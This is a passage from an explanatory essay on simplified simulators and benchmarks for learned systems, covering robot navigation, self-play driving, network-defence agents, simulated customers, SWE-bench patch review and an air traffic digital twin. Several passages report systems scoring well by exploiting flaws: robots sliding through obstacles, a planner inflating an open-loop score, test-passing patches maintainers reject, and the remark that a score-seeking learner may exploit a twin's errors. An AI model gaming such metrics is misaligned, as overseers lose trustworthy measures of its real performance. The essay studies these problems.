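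Truong and colleagues don't claim that this works for every robot. A robot that has to learn to walk or to handle objects with its fingers needs a simulator that models contact forces accurately, because those forces determine what it should do.

### Learning to drive among copies of oneself

A driving system produced a similar result on a much larger scale. In 2025, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* presented a system that learned to drive in Gigaflow, a simulator that represents traffic as objects on a map and does not render images of the road. Gigaflow can simulate 42 years of driving in an hour on eight graphics processors. The system drove 1.6 billion kilometres, which would take about 6,000 years at an average of 30 km/h, and it learned without any data from human drivers. It achieved the best results to date on three driving benchmarks, which included recorded real traffic.

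These tests were more realistic than the training, but *Pictura* (2026) points out that the systems still receive exact descriptions of the scene, which hardly any sensors on a real car could supply. The evidence for transfer therefore concerns how to drive once you know where everything is. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) tries to address this limitation with a fast simulator that produces simple images from the driver's point of view. It also describes the general tradeoff between speed and fidelity in driving simulators.

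Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu, and their failures show which omissions matter. On one set of routes in CARLA, their two networks scored 29 and 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow's system scored 93. The score combines how much of the route a system completes with penalties for breaking rules. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had 57 and 630 years of practice. They also trained on a map of Tartu, while Gigaflow's system trained on CARLA's own maps, which made the test easier for it.

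The network from Sisask and colleagues that was better at avoiding collisions with other road users did about as well at this as Gigaflow's system. A bigger problem was that the systems often ignored stop signs, because most stop lines in Tartu mean "give way" and the training had no penalty for crossing them. The researchers watched 117 of these violations. In 62%, the system had no other vehicle to wait for. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place, and in 14% it failed to stop and caused a dangerous situation.

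Self-play can teach a driver to give way, since a driver who doesn't will crash, but not to stop at an empty junction, because the simplified task in the simulator leaves out the only reason to stop.

Self-play training also leaves out human drivers. A system trained only with copies of itself may act as if everyone drives the way it does. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this difference from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play systems on real roads, and adds a reward for driving the way a model of human drivers predicts.

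### Defending a network with false alarms

Simulated computer networks leave out far more than driving simulators do. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained automated defenders in a simulator and moved them without retraining to a cyber range, a closed network of virtual machines used for security exercises. The range had 37 machines, some with simulated users who sent emails and opened files. An automated attacker spent two hours trying to take over machines. The defender could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network, but either action disrupted normal work and counted against the defender.

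One learned defender trained with perfectly reliable alerts. For the other, at every step and for each type of attack activity, the simulator had a 1% chance of producing a false alert and a 1% chance of missing a real one. The false alert rate on the real network was higher, at 3.3% with users present. The defender checked for alerts every 30 seconds, or 240 times in two hours, so this rate would produce about eight false alerts for each type of activity.

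The table shows the average total cost of successful attacks and disruption, where lower is better. The "direct" attacker headed for one particular machine, and the "exploring" attacker chose targets more randomly.

| Defender | Exploring, no users | Exploring, with users | Direct, no users | Direct, with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 11,020 | 10,875 | 2,904 | 2,883 |
| Responds to every alert by a fixed rule | 11,586 | 12,157 | 4,721 | 9,525 |
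| Learned with reliable alerts | 12,422 | 14,270 | 6,307 | 13,205 |
| Learned with false and missed alerts | 7,779 | 8,597 | 3,214 | 5,812 |
| People with experience of reading logs | not tested | 2,875 | not tested | 2,956 |

The defender trained with reliable alerts did worse than doing nothing in all four conditions. It was the best at stopping the attacker, but it shut down so many machines that the disruption outweighed the benefit. In its simulator an alert always meant an attack, so a quick response was right. Adding false and missed alerts to the training reduced the total cost by 37% to 56%, even though the simulated rate of these errors was too low.

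The improved defender still wasn't good. Against the direct attacker it did worse than doing nothing, and the five people who tried the task had much lower costs. Against the exploring attacker it appeared to do better than doing nothing, but that advantage is uncertain because its results varied widely between runs.

*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) trained a defender directly on a network of eight virtual machines with real software and simulated users, rather than in a separate simulator. An episode of 100 decisions takes about eight minutes on this network. With eight copies running for three days, the defender could complete at most about 4,300 episodes, or 430,000 decisions, even if resetting the machines took no time. Nyberg and colleagues, by comparison, used 2 million simulated steps.

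After three days of training, Du and Kiekintveld's defender had an average loss of 48 against a cautious attacker and 38 against a bold one. The better of two standard learning methods, trained on the same network for the same time, averaged 102 and 76, and a handwritten rule averaged 138 and 88. Du and Kiekintveld didn't test a defender trained in a simulator. Their network, attackers and scoring also differ from Nyberg and colleagues', so comparing the two experiments doesn't show which way of training is better.

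In the cyber range trial, a defender trained in a very simple simulator at least beat a handwritten rule on a larger network. Du and Kiekintveld's claim that no existing simulator-trained defender works on a network like theirs therefore seems too strong.

Their own method also relies on a simplified version. It learns a model of the network's behavior from network data, and the defender does most of its practice inside that model. But because the data come from the target task, the model can include details that nobody thought to program. The model has a separate part for the activity of ordinary users. Without that part, the losses rose from 48 and 38 to 62 and 48, so accounting for ordinary users helped here too.

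### Plain symbols and measuring cups

Psychologists have found something similar in people. Kaminski, Sloutsky and Heckler (2008), in *The Advantage of Abstract Examples in Learning Math*, taught students to combine three things using rules that work like addition on a clock with three hours. Some students learned the rules with arbitrary symbols, and others with familiar objects such as measuring cups, where the answer was the amount left over after filling a container. The students who had learned with symbols did better when they had to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game with the same structure.

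The cups make the rules easier to understand at first by giving a physical reason for them. But the new game involved no quantities, so students who had learned to think about leftover liquid could not apply that idea. De Bock and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2011 and added a new task that did involve physical quantities. Students who had learned with the cups did better on that task. The extra detail therefore helped or harmed depending on where students had to use what they had learned.

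### Which details a designer can leave out

These results suggest that leaving out a detail helps when it doesn't affect which action is right, because the learner gets more practice and has fewer irrelevant things to depend on, and harms when it does. Leg physics hardly affects which way to walk around a sofa, but the rate of false alerts affects whether a defender should shut down a machine. The same condition explains why simulated attackers' strategies that were tied to particular network addresses failed when the addresses changed, while a description without addresses transferred much better (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*).

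Omitting a detail often lowers performance a little, and the designer has to weigh that against the extra practice a faster version allows. Suppose that after 50 million steps on the realistic version, unfinished learning lowers the score by 30 points, and that this shortfall is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps. A simplified version that runs ten times as fast reduces the shortfall to $30/\sqrt{10} \approx 9.5$ points in the same time. It is the better choice if omitting the detail lowers the score by less than the difference, 20.5 points. With a hundred times as much computing power for both versions, the shortfalls are 3 and 0.95 points, so the simplified version is better only if omitting the detail lowers the score by less than about 2 points.

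By this reasoning, the advantage of simple simulators should shrink as computers get faster. Truong and colleagues reply that some harder tasks will always need more computing power than is available. That is probably true of research in general, but the best level of simulator detail for any one task can still rise over time.

The condition is useful only if a designer can judge whether a feature affects the right action before it causes trouble. Sometimes this is possible. Anyone who knows that Spot has its own walking controller can guess that leg physics matters little for choosing a route. Nyberg and colleagues could estimate the rate of false alerts by running the network with no attacker, since every alert would then be false.

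A designer can also build the detailed simulator but use it only to check finished strategies. Speed matters much less then, because a check needs only a few thousand runs, while training may take hundreds of millions of steps. Truong and colleagues did this when they moved strategies from the simple simulator to the one with leg physics. The strategies trained without leg physics did better there and later on the real robot.

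This check only covers details that somebody has thought of and can simulate. Nyberg and colleagues' simulator assumed that monitoring software was installed on the machine where the attacker entered the network, but in the trial the software was missing throughout by mistake. The defenders could therefore never see that machine or remove the attacker from it, although in training they had been able to block an attacker completely.

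## What a test on a simplified task can and cannot show

Engineers also use simplified tasks to test trained systems. If the test only removes difficulties from the target task, then by the inclusion argument a system fit for that task should pass, so a failure is strong evidence that the system is unfit. A pass is much weaker evidence that it is fit, because the system may still fail at whatever the test leaves out.

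Suppose engineers give a new air traffic control system a 30% chance of being fit for use, and test it on exercises without wind. Fit systems pass this test 98% of the time and unfit ones 60%. Bayes' rule gives the probability of fitness after each result:

$$P(\text{fit} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.98}{0.3 \times 0.98 + 0.7 \times 0.60} \approx 0.41$$

$$P(\text{fit} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.02}{0.3 \times 0.02 + 0.7 \times 0.40} \approx 0.02$$

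A failure nearly settles the matter, while a pass leaves the system more likely unfit than fit.

Running more exercises without wind may not help. If 60% of unfit systems have faults that only show up in wind, those systems will pass every windless exercise. Even if fit systems never failed, no number of passes could raise the probability that a system is fit above $0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.6) \approx 0.42$. A harder test would be more useful, even if some fit systems failed it. If 80% of fit systems and 10% of unfit ones pass an exercise with strong wind, a pass raises the probability to 0.77 and a failure lowers it to 0.09.

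### When a failure misleads

A failure is strong evidence that a system is unfit only if fit systems rarely fail the test. They may fail often if the test's interface differs from the target task's, for example if the simulator sends aircraft positions less often than the system expects. Suppose that for this reason only 50% of fit systems and 30% of unfit ones pass. A pass then raises the probability that a system is fit from 0.30 to 0.42, but a failure lowers it only to 0.23.

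Some simulators make the task harder by accident. *NuPlan* (2021) introduced a driving simulator built from recordings of real traffic. In one version, the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. If the tested car brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind may run into it. *NuPlan* cites earlier work in which the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation came from this lack of reaction.

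*X2Real* (2026) describes a subtler case with a robot trained entirely on real-world data. When the robot fails to put down a pair of glasses properly in the simulator, the legs may fold, and it can't recover because it has never seen folded glasses. *PolaRiS* (2025) reduces such mismatches by briefly training each strategy on simulated data before testing it. This makes the test fairer, but the tested strategy then differs slightly from the one that will run on the real robot.

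A simple check is to give the test to a few systems that already work on the target task. If they fail it, the test is probably flawed.

### Ranking and level in robot navigation

Scores on a simplified task can predict which of several systems will do best on the target task, how well each will do, or how often each will fail badly. A simplified task may be good for one of these purposes and bad for another. If every system scores 20 points higher on it than on the target task, it ranks the systems correctly but overstates how well each will do.

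Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, measured how well performance in the Habitat simulator predicts performance in a real room. They scanned a 6.5 by 10 metre room with cardboard obstacles in three layouts and copied it into the simulator. Nine navigation systems attempted the same five routes per layout in the room and in the copy, three times each. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours.

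The researchers scored each system by its success rate and by route efficiency, where a failed run counts as zero. They calculated the correlation between simulated and real scores across the nine systems. A correlation of 1 means the plotted scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| Version of the simulator | Correlation for success rate | Correlation for route efficiency | Pairs in the wrong order by efficiency |
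|---|---|---|---|
| As in a 2019 competition | 0.18 | 0.60 | 9 of 36 |
| After tuning | 0.84 | 0.88 | 5 of 36 |

The main problem with the competition version was its collision rule. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, while the real robot stopped. Some systems had learned to push into obstacles to take shortcuts. The simulator measured each slide as a straight line, even where the line went through the obstacle, so a robot's measured path could be shorter than the best possible route.

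The rule also inflated the scores of systems that had trained without it. One system, which used only an ordinary camera, scored 0.69 for route efficiency with sliding on, 0.42 with sliding off and 0.44 on the real robot.

The very low correlation for success rate is partly a ceiling effect. Nearly every system succeeded close to 100% of the time in the competition version, but success rates in the real room varied widely.

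Kadian and colleagues tuned the simulator by testing eleven levels of noise in the robot's movements, each with sliding on and off. They kept the setting with the highest correlation, which had no sliding and no noise. They suggest that their noise model may not have matched the real robot.

The tuned correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the same nine systems served both to choose the setting and to measure how good it was. With only nine systems, a standard 95% interval around 0.84 would run from about 0.41 to 0.97 even without this selection.

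Tuning improved the ranking of the nine systems more clearly than it brought their average score closer to reality. For route efficiency, they averaged 0.57 in reality, 0.67 in the competition version and 0.52 in the tuned version. Both versions correctly ranked the same system first, but the competition version barely separated it from two others. It scored 0.81 there and they each scored 0.80, while in reality it scored 0.74 and they scored 0.61 and 0.58.

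### Driving tests in which nobody drives

Tests of driving systems used to leave out the effects of the system's own decisions, a more basic omission than friction or noise. In an open-loop test, the system sees a recording of a human's drive and proposes a path at each moment. The test compares this path with the one the human took, but the car in the recording never follows the proposed path. In a closed-loop test, the system's decisions move a simulated car, so it has to deal with the results of its own mistakes.

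*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of test on NuPlan's recordings. All scores run from 0 to 100. In reactive traffic, the other cars adjust to the tested car.

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
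| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 84 | 93 | 92 |

If the hybrid is excluded, the correlation between open-loop scores and scores in reactive traffic is about −0.9. PDM-Open, the best planner in the open-loop test, receives only the centre line of its route and its own recent motion, with no information about other vehicles. That is enough to predict where a human would have driven, but when the planner controls the car, small errors build up until the car leaves the road.

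A low open-loop score was no better as evidence. IDM, a car-following formula more than twenty years old, sometimes chose a different lane from the human driver. The open-loop test penalised it heavily for this, although it drove well in that lane. An open-loop test makes the task easier by removing the accumulation of errors, but it also adds a requirement to imitate one driver. The inclusion argument therefore doesn't apply, and failing the test is only weak evidence of bad driving.

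PDM-Hybrid shows how weakly the open-loop score was related to driving. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of a proposed path. The hybrid keeps PDM-Closed's path for those two seconds and uses a learned component to adjust the rest. This raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing the driving. PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 NuPlan competition, which required high scores on both open-loop and closed-loop tests.

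Closed-loop simulation has its own artefacts. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage in reactive traffic because a similar formula controls the other cars. This probably explains little of IDM's score, since it did about as well in replayed traffic. More worryingly, the original human drives scored 94 in replayed traffic but 80 in reactive traffic. The recorded human can't respond when the other cars behave differently, so driving that was fine on the real road gets a lower score in the simulator.

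Newer tests keep the recordings but score the proposed path by its likely consequences rather than its distance from the human's path. NAVSIM plays the path forward for a few seconds and scores collisions, progress and comfort. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found that this score correlated strongly with closed-loop driving across eight systems, though it ranked some of them in the wrong order. Distance from the human's path showed no correlation across seven systems. A later version of NAVSIM adds a second stage, in which the system's observations depend on its first decision. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a strong correlation between this kind of test and closed-loop scores.

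These comparisons treat closed-loop simulation as the standard, but it is also a simplified task. They show that a test needing fewer resources can replace a more demanding simulated one, but not how well either predicts driving on real roads.

### Robot tests in 2025 and 2026

Tests of robot arms more often include a comparison with real trials. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared simulated scores for picking up objects with 752 real attempts and found a correlation of 0.96. The correlations for opening and closing things were positive but much less certain, because there were fewer real attempts. *X2Real* also reports 0.96 for success rates on general manipulation tasks, but only 0.74 over all its tasks. A simulator that predicts real results well on one kind of task may therefore do much worse on another.

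*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tests robot control strategies in a simulator trained on recordings to predict how scenes change. Simulated and real scores correlated strongly on four tasks, though the simulated scores were slightly higher. The comparison included versions of each strategy from earlier in training, which makes a high correlation easier to get because almost any simulator will give a half-trained strategy a lower score than a finished one. Correctly ranking two finished strategies that succeed 80% and 85% of the time is harder.

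Correlation can also be unstable when all the systems have similar real scores, as *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out. If the purpose is to choose a system, it makes more sense to measure the ranking directly. Spearman correlation does this by comparing only the order. Mean maximum rank violation also accounts for how much each ranking mistake matters. *SimFoundry* (2026) defines it by taking, for each system, the largest difference in real score between it and any system that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averaging these differences.

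Suppose three systems have real success rates of 80%, 78% and 40%. A simulator that swaps the top two in its ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.5 with the real ranking, and so does one that swaps the bottom two. The mean maximum rank violation is 1.3 points for the harmless swap, $(2 + 2 + 0)/3$, and 25.3 points for the harmful one, $(0 + 38 + 38)/3$.

Some simulated benchmarks have been checked against very few real trials. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared simulated and real results on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate, with three systems. Two systems succeeded in both settings and one failed in both. This agreement is encouraging, but a very poor simulator could have produced the same result.

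### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Engineers who have a few real trials can use them to correct the simulator's errors instead of discarding the simulated results. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many easily obtained predictions. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to robots, using simulated trials as the predictions.

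The engineers run $n$ real trials and simulate each of them with the same object in the same position. They also run $N$ further simulated trials. If $Y_j$ is the result of real trial $j$, $f_j$ the result of its simulated twin and $\tilde f_i$ the result of further simulated trial $i$, the estimate of the real success rate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (Y_j - f_j).$$

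The second term, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, is the average amount by which reality differs from the simulator.

Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated attempts to pick up an object, and the engineers also run 50 paired trials:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 32 | 9 |
| Simulated failure | 1 | 8 |

In these pairs, the arm succeeded 82% of the time in simulation and 66% in reality, so the correction is −16 points and the estimate is 64%. With the usual formula for large samples, the 95% margin of error is

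$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.174}{50} + \frac{0.16}{1000}} \approx 0.118,$$

where 0.174 is the variance of the differences within pairs and 0.16 the variance of the further simulated results. The 50 real trials alone would give 66% with a margin of 13.1 points. Getting the margin down to 11.8 points with real trials alone would take about 62 of them, so the simulator saves 12.

More simulated trials would hardly narrow the margin. With a million, it would still be 11.6 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the correction, which depends on the 50 pairs.

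Badithela and colleagues found similar savings on real hardware. With 60 paired trials per analysis, the method saved more than 25% of real trials for one strategy, whose real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and more than 20% for another, with a correlation of 0.59. When they tested the second strategy only from easier starting positions, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the simulator didn't help. The method improves on using real trials alone only if the differences between paired real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do.

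Multiplying all the simulated results by a weight $\lambda$ can limit the harm from a bad simulator. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes this version, which remains unbiased for any fixed weight. A weight of 0 ignores the simulator. In the example above, the best weight is about 0.64, which reduces the margin to 11.1 points.

The guarantee also requires the real and simulated trials to sample the same range of conditions, which Badithela and colleagues could only approximate. Their real trials used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Most of the extra simulated objects came from a separate digital collection, which they had filtered to remove objects unlike any of the real ones.

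### Rare failures

None of this reveals much about rare failures. If the arm drops a glass once in 1,000 attempts, 50 real trials have a 95% chance of including no drops. If the simulator doesn't model slippery glass, the simulated trials won't include any either. The corrected estimate of the average may be excellent, but it won't account for the drops.

Real trials alone are rarely enough. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 trials, engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Each of Kadian and colleagues' real runs took six minutes, and at that rate 30,000 trials would take 3,000 hours.

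A simulator can run that many trials, and it can also produce dangerous situations more often than they really happen. Engineers then weight each result by the situation's real frequency, a method called importance sampling. Suppose they estimate that a strong crosswind and a slow pilot occur together in 1 exercise out of 10,000, and an air traffic control system fails in 2% of simulated exercises with both. This combination contributes an estimated 2 failures per million exercises. But if it really occurs once in 1,000 exercises, that estimate is ten times too low. Badithela and colleagues note that researchers have used importance sampling to assess self-driving systems, but that the real distribution of situations is hard to model.

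### Simulated customers

Researchers often use simulated people to test language-model agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. In the benchmark τ-bench, the agent works for a company and has to follow its rules, while another language model plays the customer. If the simulated customer is more helpful than real customers, the test leaves out part of the difficulty.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. Many also rated the agent more generously than people did.

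An agent that does well with simulated customers who volunteer information may never have needed to ask the right questions. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), the customer gives a phone number before the agent asks for it. Like the glass doors in the tiger problem, this makes an action that gathers information unnecessary. The simulated customers' most common fault barely showed in the agent's score, so *UserProxyBench* scores the customer separately. However, it checks whether the customer follows its instructions, not whether it behaves like a person.

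Simulated customers can make an agent look better or worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated customers overestimated agents on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated them on hard ones. A simulated customer may also end the conversation too early, which would make even a good agent fail. Failing with a simulated customer is therefore weaker evidence that an agent would fail with real customers than failing a test that only removes difficulties.

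Changing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. If two agents are tested with different simulated customers, a difference of that size may come entirely from the customers. The simulated customers were also worse stand-ins for some people, especially speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. An average correction from a few real conversations could hide this if few of those conversations included such speakers.

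### Code that passes the tests

Programming benchmarks often simplify how success is measured. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, called a patch, and automatic tests determine whether it passes. On a real project, a maintainer also has to accept the patch.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 patches by five language models (METR, 2026). The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore counted 68% as a full score. The models' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below their score on the automatic tests with this adjustment, and 35 points below without it.

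About half of the patches that passed the automatic tests would not have been accepted, even after the adjustment. Some were just badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others didn't fix the problem or broke something else in the program.

Maintainer review could also change how the models rank. The maintainers reviewed 61 passing patches from GPT-5 and 60 from Claude 4 Opus, so the two models did about equally well on the automatic tests. But METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than the Claude models'. METR also found some evidence that acceptance rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but this difference mostly disappeared when it included only the models that had been the best at their release.

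Failing the automatic tests was much stronger evidence about a patch's validity than passing them. METR had the maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. With so few problems, though, the true share of such problems could be as high as 19%.

Faulty tests of this kind matter more as models improve. Suppose 4 of 100 problems have tests that reject correct patches. A model that can solve half of the problems fails about 52, and about 2 of those failed patches are correct. A model that can solve 98 fails about 6, and about 4 of those patches are correct. A failure is therefore strong evidence that the weaker model's patch is wrong, but most of the stronger model's failures are due to faulty tests.

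METR does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after a review. The newest model in the comparison was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the gap may be larger or smaller for later models.

### Tests of automated network defence and attack

Weak tests are common in research that applies deep reinforcement learning to computer security. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 such papers from 2018 to 2025. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 methodological problems and found 5.8 per paper on average. In 41% of the papers, the task was at least partly too simple or contrived. About 61% didn't deal adequately with hidden information, and 55% didn't fully account for changes over time, most often in the behaviour of attackers or other participants.

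McFadden and colleagues' own experiments show what such tests can miss. One experiment used a program that looks for security holes in websites by trying to hide database commands in ordinary input. Many sites clean their input first, which makes this harder. The researchers trained one version of the program only on sites that don't clean their input and another on a mixture of sites that do and don't, then tested each version on both kinds. The figures are averages over 20 runs.

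| Training | Holes found without cleaning | Holes found with cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Only sites without cleaning | 88.7% | 29.8% |
| Both kinds of site | 88.5% | 41.1% |

The two versions are indistinguishable on the simplified test. The version with broader training found 11 points more on the realistic test, although the uncertainty intervals overlap a little. This is also a very clear example of the asymmetry, which is expected when the broader training includes the simpler sites.

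McFadden and colleagues filled a gap left by Bates and colleagues by training network defenders in MiniCAGE with one order of moves and testing them with both orders. Scores are negative, and 0 is the best possible.

| Order in training | Tested with the attacker first | Tested with the defender first |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 | −21.0 |
| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 |

If researchers had tested each defender only with the move order it trained on, the two would have looked about equally good. But the defender trained to move first did disastrously when the attacker moved first, while the other did only slightly worse when it had to move first. Neither order is the other with a difficulty removed, so researchers couldn't have used the inclusion argument to predict which defender would cope better with the switch.

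Each defender scored lower against the attacker it had not trained against. Of the two simulated attackers, the direct one heads straight for the critical server, and the thorough one tries to take over the whole network on the way there. Against the direct attacker, the defender trained on the thorough one scored −79.0, compared with −19.0 for the defender trained on the direct one. Against the thorough attacker, the defender trained on the direct one scored −104.1, compared with −61.0 for the defender trained on the thorough one.

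A good score can also come from the simplified task itself rather than anything the system learned. In another of McFadden and colleagues' experiments, a program changed descriptions of malicious software until a detector no longer recognised them. Choosing changes at random worked well because the available changes were very effective. Half of the papers in the review did not fully separate the effect of learning from the effect of the task itself. Running a random strategy on the same test is an easy way to check how much the task contributes to the score.

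## Building a safety argument for a learned decision system

A test score shows how well a system performs in the test environment. Anyone who wants to put the system to work also needs reasons to think that it is fit for the actual operation. Safety engineers set out such reasons in an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is fit for a stated use. If the system learned or took its tests on a simplified task, the case has to answer four questions:

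1. What did the simplified task leave out?
2. Why is each omission harmless, or why did it make the task harder?
3. How closely does the simulator match the target task in everything else, and how did engineers measure this?
4. Under what conditions may the system operate, and what happens outside them?

An air traffic simulator can leave out the cabin crew, because a controller's instructions don't depend on them. Simulated pilots who respond more slowly than real ones usually make the task harder. Leaving out holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait, affects safety without making the task harder, so the safety argument has to include a restriction that keeps the system from handling traffic that needs them.

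A rough calculation shows how the answers fit together. Suppose the system fails in a fraction $p$ of simulated hours, the simulator's errors hide at most a further fraction $\delta$, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the hours in use fall outside the tested conditions. If the system might fail in every one of those untested hours, its failure rate in use is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)(p+\delta)+\varepsilon.$$

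With $p$ at 1 in 10,000, $\delta$ at 2 in 10,000 and $\varepsilon$ at 1 in 1,000, the limit is about 13 failures in 10,000 hours, and 10 of those come from untested conditions. More simulated hours would only improve the estimate of $p$, the smallest of the three.

### Project Bluebird's digital twin

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the company that controls most of the UK's airspace. Carvell and colleagues, who work on the project, blame the mismatch between academic versions of air traffic control and the real job on researchers who simplify the task to suit their chosen method. Controllers' current software warns them of possible conflicts but doesn't suggest how to resolve them. The closest thing to an automated controller is ARGOS, a prototype from the European organisation Eurocontrol based on handwritten rules.

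The complaint is plausible, but the slow progress of automation is weak evidence for it. Carvell and colleagues themselves note in their work on action-stacking that safety requirements and the difficulty of changing aircraft equipment also slow new technology in this field.

Bluebird uses a digital twin, a simulator of a particular real system that draws on data from that system. Its twin covers the high-altitude airspace controlled from the London Area Control Centre. An AI agent, which can be any program that gives instructions to aircraft, controls one or more sectors, while aircraft elsewhere repeat their recorded flights. The twin simulates the aircraft under the agent's control by combining standard equations of flight with corrections learned from past flights. It varies these corrections at random to reproduce the variation in real aircraft performance.

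*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out an assurance case for the twin. Its main claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses of training and testing agents. Four lines of argument support this claim, covering the incoming data, the twin's representation of the airspace, its predictions of where aircraft will go, and its connection to the agents. Each depends on the one before, since even a good prediction method gives wrong results if an instruction was recorded wrongly. For example, the records sometimes label "descend when ready" as "descend now". The researchers correct this by using radar data to measure how long the pilot waited.

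Keane and colleagues argue for accuracy and fidelity, not safety, and they don't yet claim to have shown even those. The case lists the evidence they need.

It also records what the twin leaves out. The twin can't simulate holding patterns or instructions that take effect at a given distance from a point, and it treats an instruction to fly at a given speed "or greater" as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. An aircraft that flies 30 knots faster than simulated will be 5 nautical miles ahead of its simulated position after ten minutes, which is the full required separation.

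### How the project measured fidelity

NATS trains its controllers at a college with its own simulator. To test whether the twin reproduces the college's exercises, the researchers fed it the trainees' instructions and compared where each aircraft went in the twin and in the college's simulator. Instructors suggested accepting errors of up to 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet (5 flight levels) vertically, which are half the required separation of 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet.

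| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Three exam exercises, twin against college simulator | 92% to 100% of aircraft within the thresholds; average errors of 0.17 to 0.26 miles and 10 to 37 feet |
| 31 practice exercises, twin against college simulator | Average errors well below the thresholds in every exercise |
| Real aircraft descending, one week in July 2019 | Average error in descent rate of 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the industry's standard model |

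The thresholds allow a larger error in the distance between two aircraft than in the position of either one, because the two can be wrong in opposite directions. Two aircraft that pass 6 miles apart in the college simulator could pass 1 mile apart in the twin, with each still within 2.5 miles of its proper position, which would turn a safe encounter into a conflict. The measured errors are more reassuring, since errors of a quarter of a mile each can change the distance by at most half a mile. The researchers also checked by hand every aircraft that exceeded a threshold, to make sure the error neither created nor removed a conflict.

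The first two comparisons show only that one simulator agrees with another. The comparison with real aircraft is more relevant to operations, and its errors are larger. If an aircraft's descent rate stayed wrong by 566 feet per minute, its height would be off by more than 500 feet in less than a minute.

The twin is meant to make up for this by producing a realistic range of flights rather than a single prediction. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the simulated and real distributions of descent time differed by at most 15.8 percentage points at any given time. Keane and colleagues haven't set a limit for this difference. For now they judge the twin by whether the distributions look similar and whether new versions of the model improve on old ones. This is reasonable during development, but an assurance case needs a limit that the twin could fail to meet.

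The comparison with the college simulator also used only instructions from trainees. An automated agent may give instructions that no trainee would, putting aircraft in situations where nobody has checked the twin. A learner that searches for high scores is especially likely to find such situations if the twin's errors there raise its score. Engineers could address this by replaying the agent's own instructions through the college's software and measuring the errors again. Keane and colleagues assume that engineers can assure the twin separately from the agents, but acknowledge the related problem that the two together may behave in ways that examining either one alone would not reveal.

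### An exam for trainee controllers

Bluebird tests its agents with exercises from the first course that NATS's trainee controllers take. The course lasts five months and uses a fictional sector called Medway. Trainees must pass it before starting advanced training, so even a perfect result wouldn't qualify a person to control real traffic.

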